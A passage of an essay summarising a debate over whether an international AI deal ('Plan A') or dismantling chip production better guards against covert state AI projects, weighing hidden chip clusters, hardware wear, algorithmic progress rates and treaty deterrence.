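A Plan A author replied that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but that hidden chips would matter more after it. Under Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little strategic advantage, because many countries would have much larger projects. After a dismantling, the same cluster might be the most powerful in the world. The author imagines negotiations over restarting AI development continuing through 2040 while a secret team makes its algorithms 10 or 100 times more efficient. The team would then be a few years from automating AI research, and might have superintelligence a few years after that. No other country would have comparable AI to respond with.

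The advocate of dismantling answers that few governments could assemble such a cluster, and that the two most able to would be afraid to try. A state that had watched its rivals blow up their own chip factories would have little reason to doubt that they were serious. The commenter puts the chance that espionage would expose a covert project above 70 percent, and expects the other powers to bomb it. The chips might also fail after about five years, with no factory to make replacements. Even a successful project would need robots, factories and weapons before it could dominate anyone, and these would be easy to notice in a world without advanced computing.

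On this view, a secret breakthrough would be more dangerous under Plan A, because a covert team with a smarter AI could seize a few percent of the enormous legal data centres and connect the AI to an economy already full of robots and drones. Tom Davidson, whose criticism Larsen cites, makes the related objection that the deal would accumulate "dry tinder", a large stock of chips that governments could turn to AI research as soon as the agreement broke down.

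The argument about wear is weaker than it sounds. At Meta's reported failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would still have about 42,000 working after five years even if every failure were permanent, and it could have many more because technicians can repair most failures. Over decades, though, wear would favour a halt, since the covert project couldn't replace its losses.

### Algorithmic progress and deterrence

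The danger from those 100,000 chips depends mainly on how fast a secret team can improve its algorithms. The table shows how many chips running the original algorithms it would take to match them after ten years, ignoring wear.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain after ten years | 100,000 chips then do the work of |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 3-fold | 310,000 |
| 50% | 58-fold | 5.8 million |
| threefold | 59,000-fold | 5.9 billion |

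The rate of 12 percent a year follows from Scher's guess that a research ban could cut work on frontier AI to a tenth. At that rate, the hidden cluster would still be far behind a single leading company of 2029. Rahman assumes 50 percent a year for a strict treaty, which would give the cluster more than half the effective compute of such a company. This is roughly the danger the Plan A author describes. At the historical rate, which is the third estimate, even a cluster of 16 chips would eventually matter, and neither plan would be safe for long.

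The historical rate of algorithmic progress came from a whole field with far more chips, so a secret team would probably advance more slowly. One commenter estimates that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. A reply to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* on LessWrong adds that sudden improvements in model design that need far less compute than the leading projects use have been rare. Both points strengthen the case for a halt, because a covert team would lack large clusters for experiments and would have little new research to copy. AI systems that can do research themselves would weaken that case, because past rates of discovery would then be a poor guide.

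It is also uncertain whether the risk of exposure would deter a government from cheating. By the rule Parshall uses, a 70 percent chance of exposure deters a government only if its gain from success would be less than about 2.3 times the penalty. Bombing would be a severe penalty, but sole possession of advanced AI could be worth far more to a government that expected to control it. Dismantling chip production would make a large covert cluster more conspicuous, since fewer legal ones would remain, but it would also increase the gain from successful cheating. That gain is smaller under Plan A, provided that legal projects stay ahead of covert ones.

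Another commenter points out that fear of AI doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. Two frightened governments might agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain power by slightly exceeding it. The advocate of dismantling replies that countries sometimes keep agreements even when breaking them would benefit them. Deterrence would be strongest if leaders believed that superintelligence would probably destroy them too, because they would then gain nothing by building it first.

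Larsen also suggests studying an intermediate option called GPU arms control, in which countries would cap their stock of AI chips or the number they add each year. This would leave fewer chips available for AI development if the deal collapsed, and Larsen expects limits on compute to be easier to enforce than limits on algorithms. But if governments held the world's stock at 20 million chips, legal projects could not keep growing until 300,000 hidden chips became an insignificant share. Inspectors would have to find the hidden chips or wait for them to wear out.
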